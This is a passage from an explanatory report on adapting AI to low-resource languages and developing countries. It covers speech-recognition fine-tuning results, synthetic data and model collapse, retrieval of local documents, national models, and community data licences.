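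However, national income leaves out some of the benefits the trials measure. A Ghanaian pupil who learns an extra year of mathematics adds nothing to output until she starts work, perhaps ten years later. The IMF's estimates go no further ahead than that. If a mother in Kenya recognizes a dangerous symptom in time, her child's survival hardly affects national income. A poor country could therefore gain much less income from AI than the United States and still benefit a great deal.

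## What local data collection and model adaptation can change

Several of the tools that did well in trials were existing models adapted to local conditions. A team can adapt a model by adding recordings, text or a searchable set of documents, usually for a tiny fraction of the cost of building a new one.

### Recording and transcribing speech

The clearest measurements come from speech recognition. Most African languages have fewer than 10 hours of audio that developers can use with a clear licence, according to the World Bank. Researchers score a speech recognizer by its word error rate,

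(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *N* is the number of words the person said, *S* is the number the software replaced with other words, *D* is the number it left out and *I* is the number it added. The rate can exceed 100 percent. If someone says ten words and the software writes 25 wrong ones, it is 250 percent.

*How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (Akera, Nafula and colleagues, 2025) reports on fine-tuning Whisper, OpenAI's open speech model, with different amounts of speech in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project by Google and African partners. More than 5,000 people described pictures in their own words in 19 languages, and local experts transcribed 2,340 hours of the recordings. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on the transcribed speech, one language at a time.

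| Language | Model | Speech added | Word error before | Word error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | Whisper (OpenAI) | 50 hours | 44.4% | 12.5% |
| Kinyarwanda | Whisper (OpenAI) | 1,400 hours | 44.4% | 7.1% |
| Average of 19 languages | Whisper (OpenAI) | About 100 hours each | 122.5% | 51.2% |
| Average of 19 languages | Gemma 3n (Google) | About 100 hours each | 98.1% | 43.4% |
| Average of 19 languages | MMS (Meta) | About 100 hours each | 51.2% (17 languages) | 42.3% |

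The size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting point. Whisper officially covers only four of the 19 languages, so its score before fine-tuning was very poor and almost any training would have helped. MMS already covered most of them, and its error rate fell by only about a sixth. The most dramatic result also started from a very poor score. *Swivuriso* (2025), from a South African project, reports that fine-tuning a smaller version of Whisper cut its word error rate in Setswana from 223 to 13 percent.

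Training on one hour of Kinyarwanda speech slightly raised the word error rate, but the first 50 hours removed more than 70 percent of the errors. After that, each doubling of the data removed roughly a tenth of the remaining errors. If the same pattern held for other languages, a project that could afford to record 1,400 hours would do far more good by recording 50 hours in each of 28 languages than 1,400 hours in one.

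Most of them probably wouldn't do as well, because the Kinyarwanda recordings were unusually clean, with one speaker at a time and little background noise. With 270 hours of Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, the average error rate was still 30 percent. But 39 percent of the clips with the worst scores had a noisy or unclear human transcript, so the software may have been right about some words counted as wrong. Akera and colleagues therefore suggest collecting 50 to 200 hours and then correcting the transcripts before recording more.

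Computing adds little to the cost of adapting a model. Training on 50 hours of speech took four and a half hours, which would cost less than $15 on one chip at $3 an hour. If each hour of speech takes eight hours to transcribe, transcribing all 50 would take one person ten weeks of full-time work.

Projects can also license existing recordings. In Malawi, a partnership between the World Bank and the country's research network signed 15 agreements with media houses and government agencies. The available audio in Chichewa grew from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at an estimated cost of under $10 an hour. But broadcasts don't usually come with transcripts, so a team training a speech recognizer on them would also have to pay for transcription.

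Someone also has to choose which languages to support first. Occhini and colleagues propose an index to find communities that could support language technology but have little of it. The index combines 29 measures of a language's existing AI resources, its speakers' internet access and their social and economic conditions. It is useful for finding quick successes, but using it could steer money away from the communities that have the least.

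### Translated and synthetic text

Text takes longer to collect than speech, so developers sometimes generate it instead. They can machine-translate English pages into Hausa, for example, or have a strong model write new Hausa text. The World Bank reports that Amazon has used synthetic text to improve its multilingual models where real text was scarce, but gives no before-and-after scores. The evidence that synthetic text helps in low-resource languages is therefore weaker than the evidence for recordings.

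The main technical danger is "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output get worse with each round. Rare words show how this can happen. Suppose a Hausa farming term makes up one in a million words, and a model writes a million words of training text for its successor. The chance that the term never appears is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

and if it doesn't appear, the successor has no way to learn it. Research cited by the World Bank suggests that adding synthetic text to real text, instead of replacing it, could prevent the collapse. A language with very little real text has less to mix in, so it is probably more exposed.

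Translation also can't add information that the English text lacks. A translated textbook can help a model learn to explain fractions in Hausa. But translating a million American web pages would produce Hausa text about subjects such as American health insurance, with no new information about markets in Kano.

### Searching local documents

Facts about a place don't have to be in a model's weights. With retrieval, software looks up relevant documents when someone asks a question. It first splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way and compares the two vectors, *a* and *b*, using

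similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

which is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The software then gives the model the best-matching passages along with the question. If a tax rate changes, an official can replace one page and nobody has to retrain anything.

Retrieval works well for facts that someone has published. When Moayeri and colleagues tested a model on national statistics, web search nearly closed the accuracy gap between country income groups. Retrieval works less well if the model reads the language badly. Retrieved passages also take up space in the context window, which is a problem in Amharic or Khmer.

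Many governments would first have to turn paper records into text. The 2026 World Bank report cites a study in which generative AI digitized large tables at a fiftieth of the cost of outsourcing. The share of tables with structural errors fell from 61.4 percent to 0.35 percent. This may be the cheapest form of local data collection, because governments already have the records.

The bank's test suggests that publishing them would help. Its analysts asked four leading models questions that citizens ask, such as how to renew an identity card, covering 20 public services in 166 countries. Countries where English is the main official language scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than others with similar incomes and similarly prepared governments. Scores ranged from roughly 6 to 10, so the advantage is modest. The bank suspects that it comes from the make-up of the training data rather than from better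 services. It could also arise because English-speaking countries share administrative traditions, so a model trained on British procedures can predict Zambian ones.

Models also gave better answers about countries that ranked higher on a United Nations index of digital government. The bank recommends that governments put clear, step-by-step instructions on open web pages instead of in scanned images or behind logins, and avoid blocking legitimate AI tools. Chatbots could retrieve such pages immediately, and developers could train on them later.

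### Whether new datasets are the only solution

Misra and colleagues call building high-quality datasets the "only solution" to models' poor performance in low-resource languages. They studied AI use and didn't compare ways of improving a model, so this is an opinion that needs other evidence.

Fine-tuning on recordings in a language can make speech recognition in that language more accurate. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on recordings in 19 languages. The best existing model that covered all 19 had an average word error rate of 52.3 percent, while the best fine-tuned models reached 31.5 percent. Training a model only on the other languages was not a substitute for training on recordings in the missing language, and neither was giving it a few examples of that language when it transcribed.

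In Lingala, a language of the two Congos, Meta's MMS had an error rate of 29.5 percent without any of the new recordings, slightly better than every model that Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned. But Meta had already trained MMS on other recordings of Lingala, so the language evidently had enough data before this project started.

Training on other languages can reduce the amount of data a speech model needs for a given language. Older speech systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours, while Whisper did well with 50 hours of Kinyarwanda because it had already learned from 680,000 hours of speech in many languages. *Speech Language Models for Under-Represented Languages* (2025) reports a similar benefit for Wolof. An existing Meta model given further training on Wolof recognized the language better than a model that another company had trained from scratch on 65,000 hours of African speech.

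For written text, "only" is too strong. OpenAI's o1-preview did much better than GPT-4o on exam questions in African languages. OpenAI may have added some African text between the two models, but the main difference was that o1-preview reasons before it answers. Better tokenizers have cut costs in Hindi and Amharic, and retrieval has supplied missing statistics. None of these methods would teach a model to recognize the sounds of Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana, or to describe a custom that nobody has recorded, so Misra and colleagues are right about those cases.

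### Adopt, adapt and then advance

The World Bank advises most developing countries to adopt existing AI tools, adapt them where they fit badly, and only then consider advancing the technology. Adopting is quick because the seller provides most of what a tool needs, but it leaves the buyer dependent on the seller. Adapting takes local data, computing power and engineers. Very few countries have the money to advance the technology.

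Developers can sometimes adapt a tool without collecting data. A service called Ask Viamo Anything lets people in countries such as Zambia and Pakistan call a local number on a basic phone, ask a question aloud and hear an answer. Its designers adapted it for people who have no internet connection and may not be able to read.

The bank also warns that solving one problem often exposes the next. In the Thai clinics where poor lighting hampered Google's eye-screening system, slow internet connections also meant that uploads took more than a minute, compared with seconds in the laboratory. Training the system on more Thai photographs might have helped with the lighting but not with the uploads.

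Better local data may help a government body such as a health ministry more than a business such as a shop. In a World Bank survey of firms in six developing countries, those that didn't use AI mainly cited cost and a lack of knowledge. Governments, by contrast, most often named the quality and availability of data as the obstacle.

The weakness of this advice is that adaptation relies on other people's models. The share of notable new models that others could download fell from 56 percent in 2020 to 40 percent in 2025, according to figures in the bank's report. Countries that depend on open models could end up with outdated ones, which would matter most for tasks such as detecting fraud, where criminals can use the latest tools.

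### National and regional models

Some governments have decided not to depend on foreign models. India's government gave the company Sarvam AI access to more than 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for six months to build models in India. If the chips ran the whole time, they provided about 17.5 million chip-hours of computing, worth roughly $50 million at $3 an hour. In February 2026 Sarvam released two models trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Nearly 200 specialists from more than 60 institutions in 15 countries developed Latam-GPT more cheaply, by further training a Meta model.

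Supporters of national models can point out that a country keeps its own model even if a foreign company shuts down or a foreign government restricts exports. A national team can also prioritize languages that would never be profitable to serve, and its members learn skills they can use elsewhere.

The World Bank also makes a political argument that countries may need several language models, so that no single foreign one dominates public debate. It bases this on experiments in which people who used a model with a slant shifted their opinions towards that slant, and groups who wrote with the same model produced less varied text. The bank sees the greatest need where a fragile peace depends on people accepting different views. However, the experiments measured only short-term effects, and a single national model under government control could narrow debate even more than a foreign one.

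The first argument against national models is their price. For far less than $50 million, a government could record and transcribe 50 hours of speech in each of its country's larger languages, digitize its court rulings and fine-tune an open model on both. A national model also gives a country less independence than its supporters often suggest, because it still runs on imported chips. The bank notes that Nvidia, which sells those chips, is among the most visible promoters of "sovereign AI". New data centres may also sit idle in countries without enough engineers, start-ups and affordable electricity.

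General models can also outperform local ones. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes an open speech recognition system from Meta that covers more than 1,600 languages. Olufemi and colleagues compared its largest version with models they had fine-tuned on African recordings. The fine-tuned models were much more accurate when people described pictures in their own words. But when people read aloud in six of the languages, the general model had an average error rate of 31.4 percent. The best fine-tuned models averaged 42.0 percent, up from 36.7 percent before fine-tuning.

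The general model may have trained on the test recordings, which would have given it an unfair advantage. But larger general models tend to handle more languages well, as *AfriVox-v2* (2026) also found when it compared versions of Omnilingual on African speech. Among chatbots, GPT-4 roughly matched Naver's HyperCLOVA X on questions about daily life in South Korea.

The World Bank's report gives no test scores for Latam-GPT or Sarvam's models, so it doesn't show whether they serve people better than the alternatives. When money is short, datasets look like the safer investment because a model goes out of date within a year or two. The 19-language recordings have already improved models from three companies and can improve later ones too.

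Neighbouring countries could also share a model. When Olufemi and colleagues trained one model on all 19 languages, its average error rate was 32.5 percent, only one point higher than the average for 19 separate models. But training the shared model for longer improved its accuracy in some languages and reduced it in others. The error rate in Tigrinya, which had plenty of recordings, fell from 40.5 to 36.7 percent, while in Acholi, which had few, it rose from 33.1 to 35.0 percent. Countries that share a model would have to agree on how much weight to give languages with few recordings.

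The most accurate model isn't always the most useful. On a single processor thread, the kind of computing a cheap device might offer, the most accurate fine-tuned models took four to five times as long to transcribe speech as the speaker took to say it. A simpler version got 35 percent of words wrong, compared with 31.5 percent, but transcribed speech about four times faster than people speak.

### Who controls the data

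A community that records its language has to decide who may use the recordings. The African partners in the WAXAL project led the collection and kept ownership of the data, which they released under a licence that lets anyone use it, including commercially, as long as they give credit. The three models that Diack and colleagues improved with the data all come from American companies. But the licence also let Olufemi and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University's campus in Rwanda, publish more than 100 fine-tuned models within months, without having to negotiate for permission.

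The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License tries to get both benefits by treating users differently according to where they are. People in Africa and other developing countries can reuse the data and share it within those regions. If they change the dataset, they must release the new version under the same licence. Users from elsewhere must follow the same rules and give the providers of African data something in return, such as royalties.

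New Zealand's Kaitiakitanga License is stricter. More than 2,500 Māori people contributed recordings for a tool that recognizes their language. The licence allows uses that benefit Māori and forbids surveillance, tracking and discrimination. It also limits other organizations' ability to build Māori datasets or language models. This protects the community from companies that would sell its language back to it, but the big general chatbots will probably improve more slowly in Māori as a result.

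How much a community can charge for its data depends on what the data are worth to developers. If Yoruba recordings were worth $300,000 to each of five companies, for example, charging each one $100,000 would raise $500,000 and still leave every company better off. At $400,000, none would pay, and Yoruba speakers would get neither money nor better chatbots. Data in a language whose speakers are few or poor might be worth almost nothing to a company, and the cost of negotiating could be enough to deter it. Charging only foreign companies at least avoids shutting out local universities.

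These licences work only if they are enforced. Developers have trained most of the advanced models on web data without regard to licences, the World Bank says, and outsiders can rarely tell which datasets a company used. A California law now requires developers of generative AI to publish information about the sources and ownership of their training data, which could make violations easier to find. A village association that found a violation would still need a lawyer to act on it. Even states struggle with enforcement. Italy's data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI 20 million euros in 2022 for unlawfully processing personal data, and the fine remains unenforced.

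In Malawi, the partnership that licensed the Chichewa broadcasts lets researchers use the data for noncommercial purposes. Companies would pay a subscription, which would compensate the people who made the broadcasts and cover part of the running costs. It is not yet clear whether enough companies will pay for Chichewa data.
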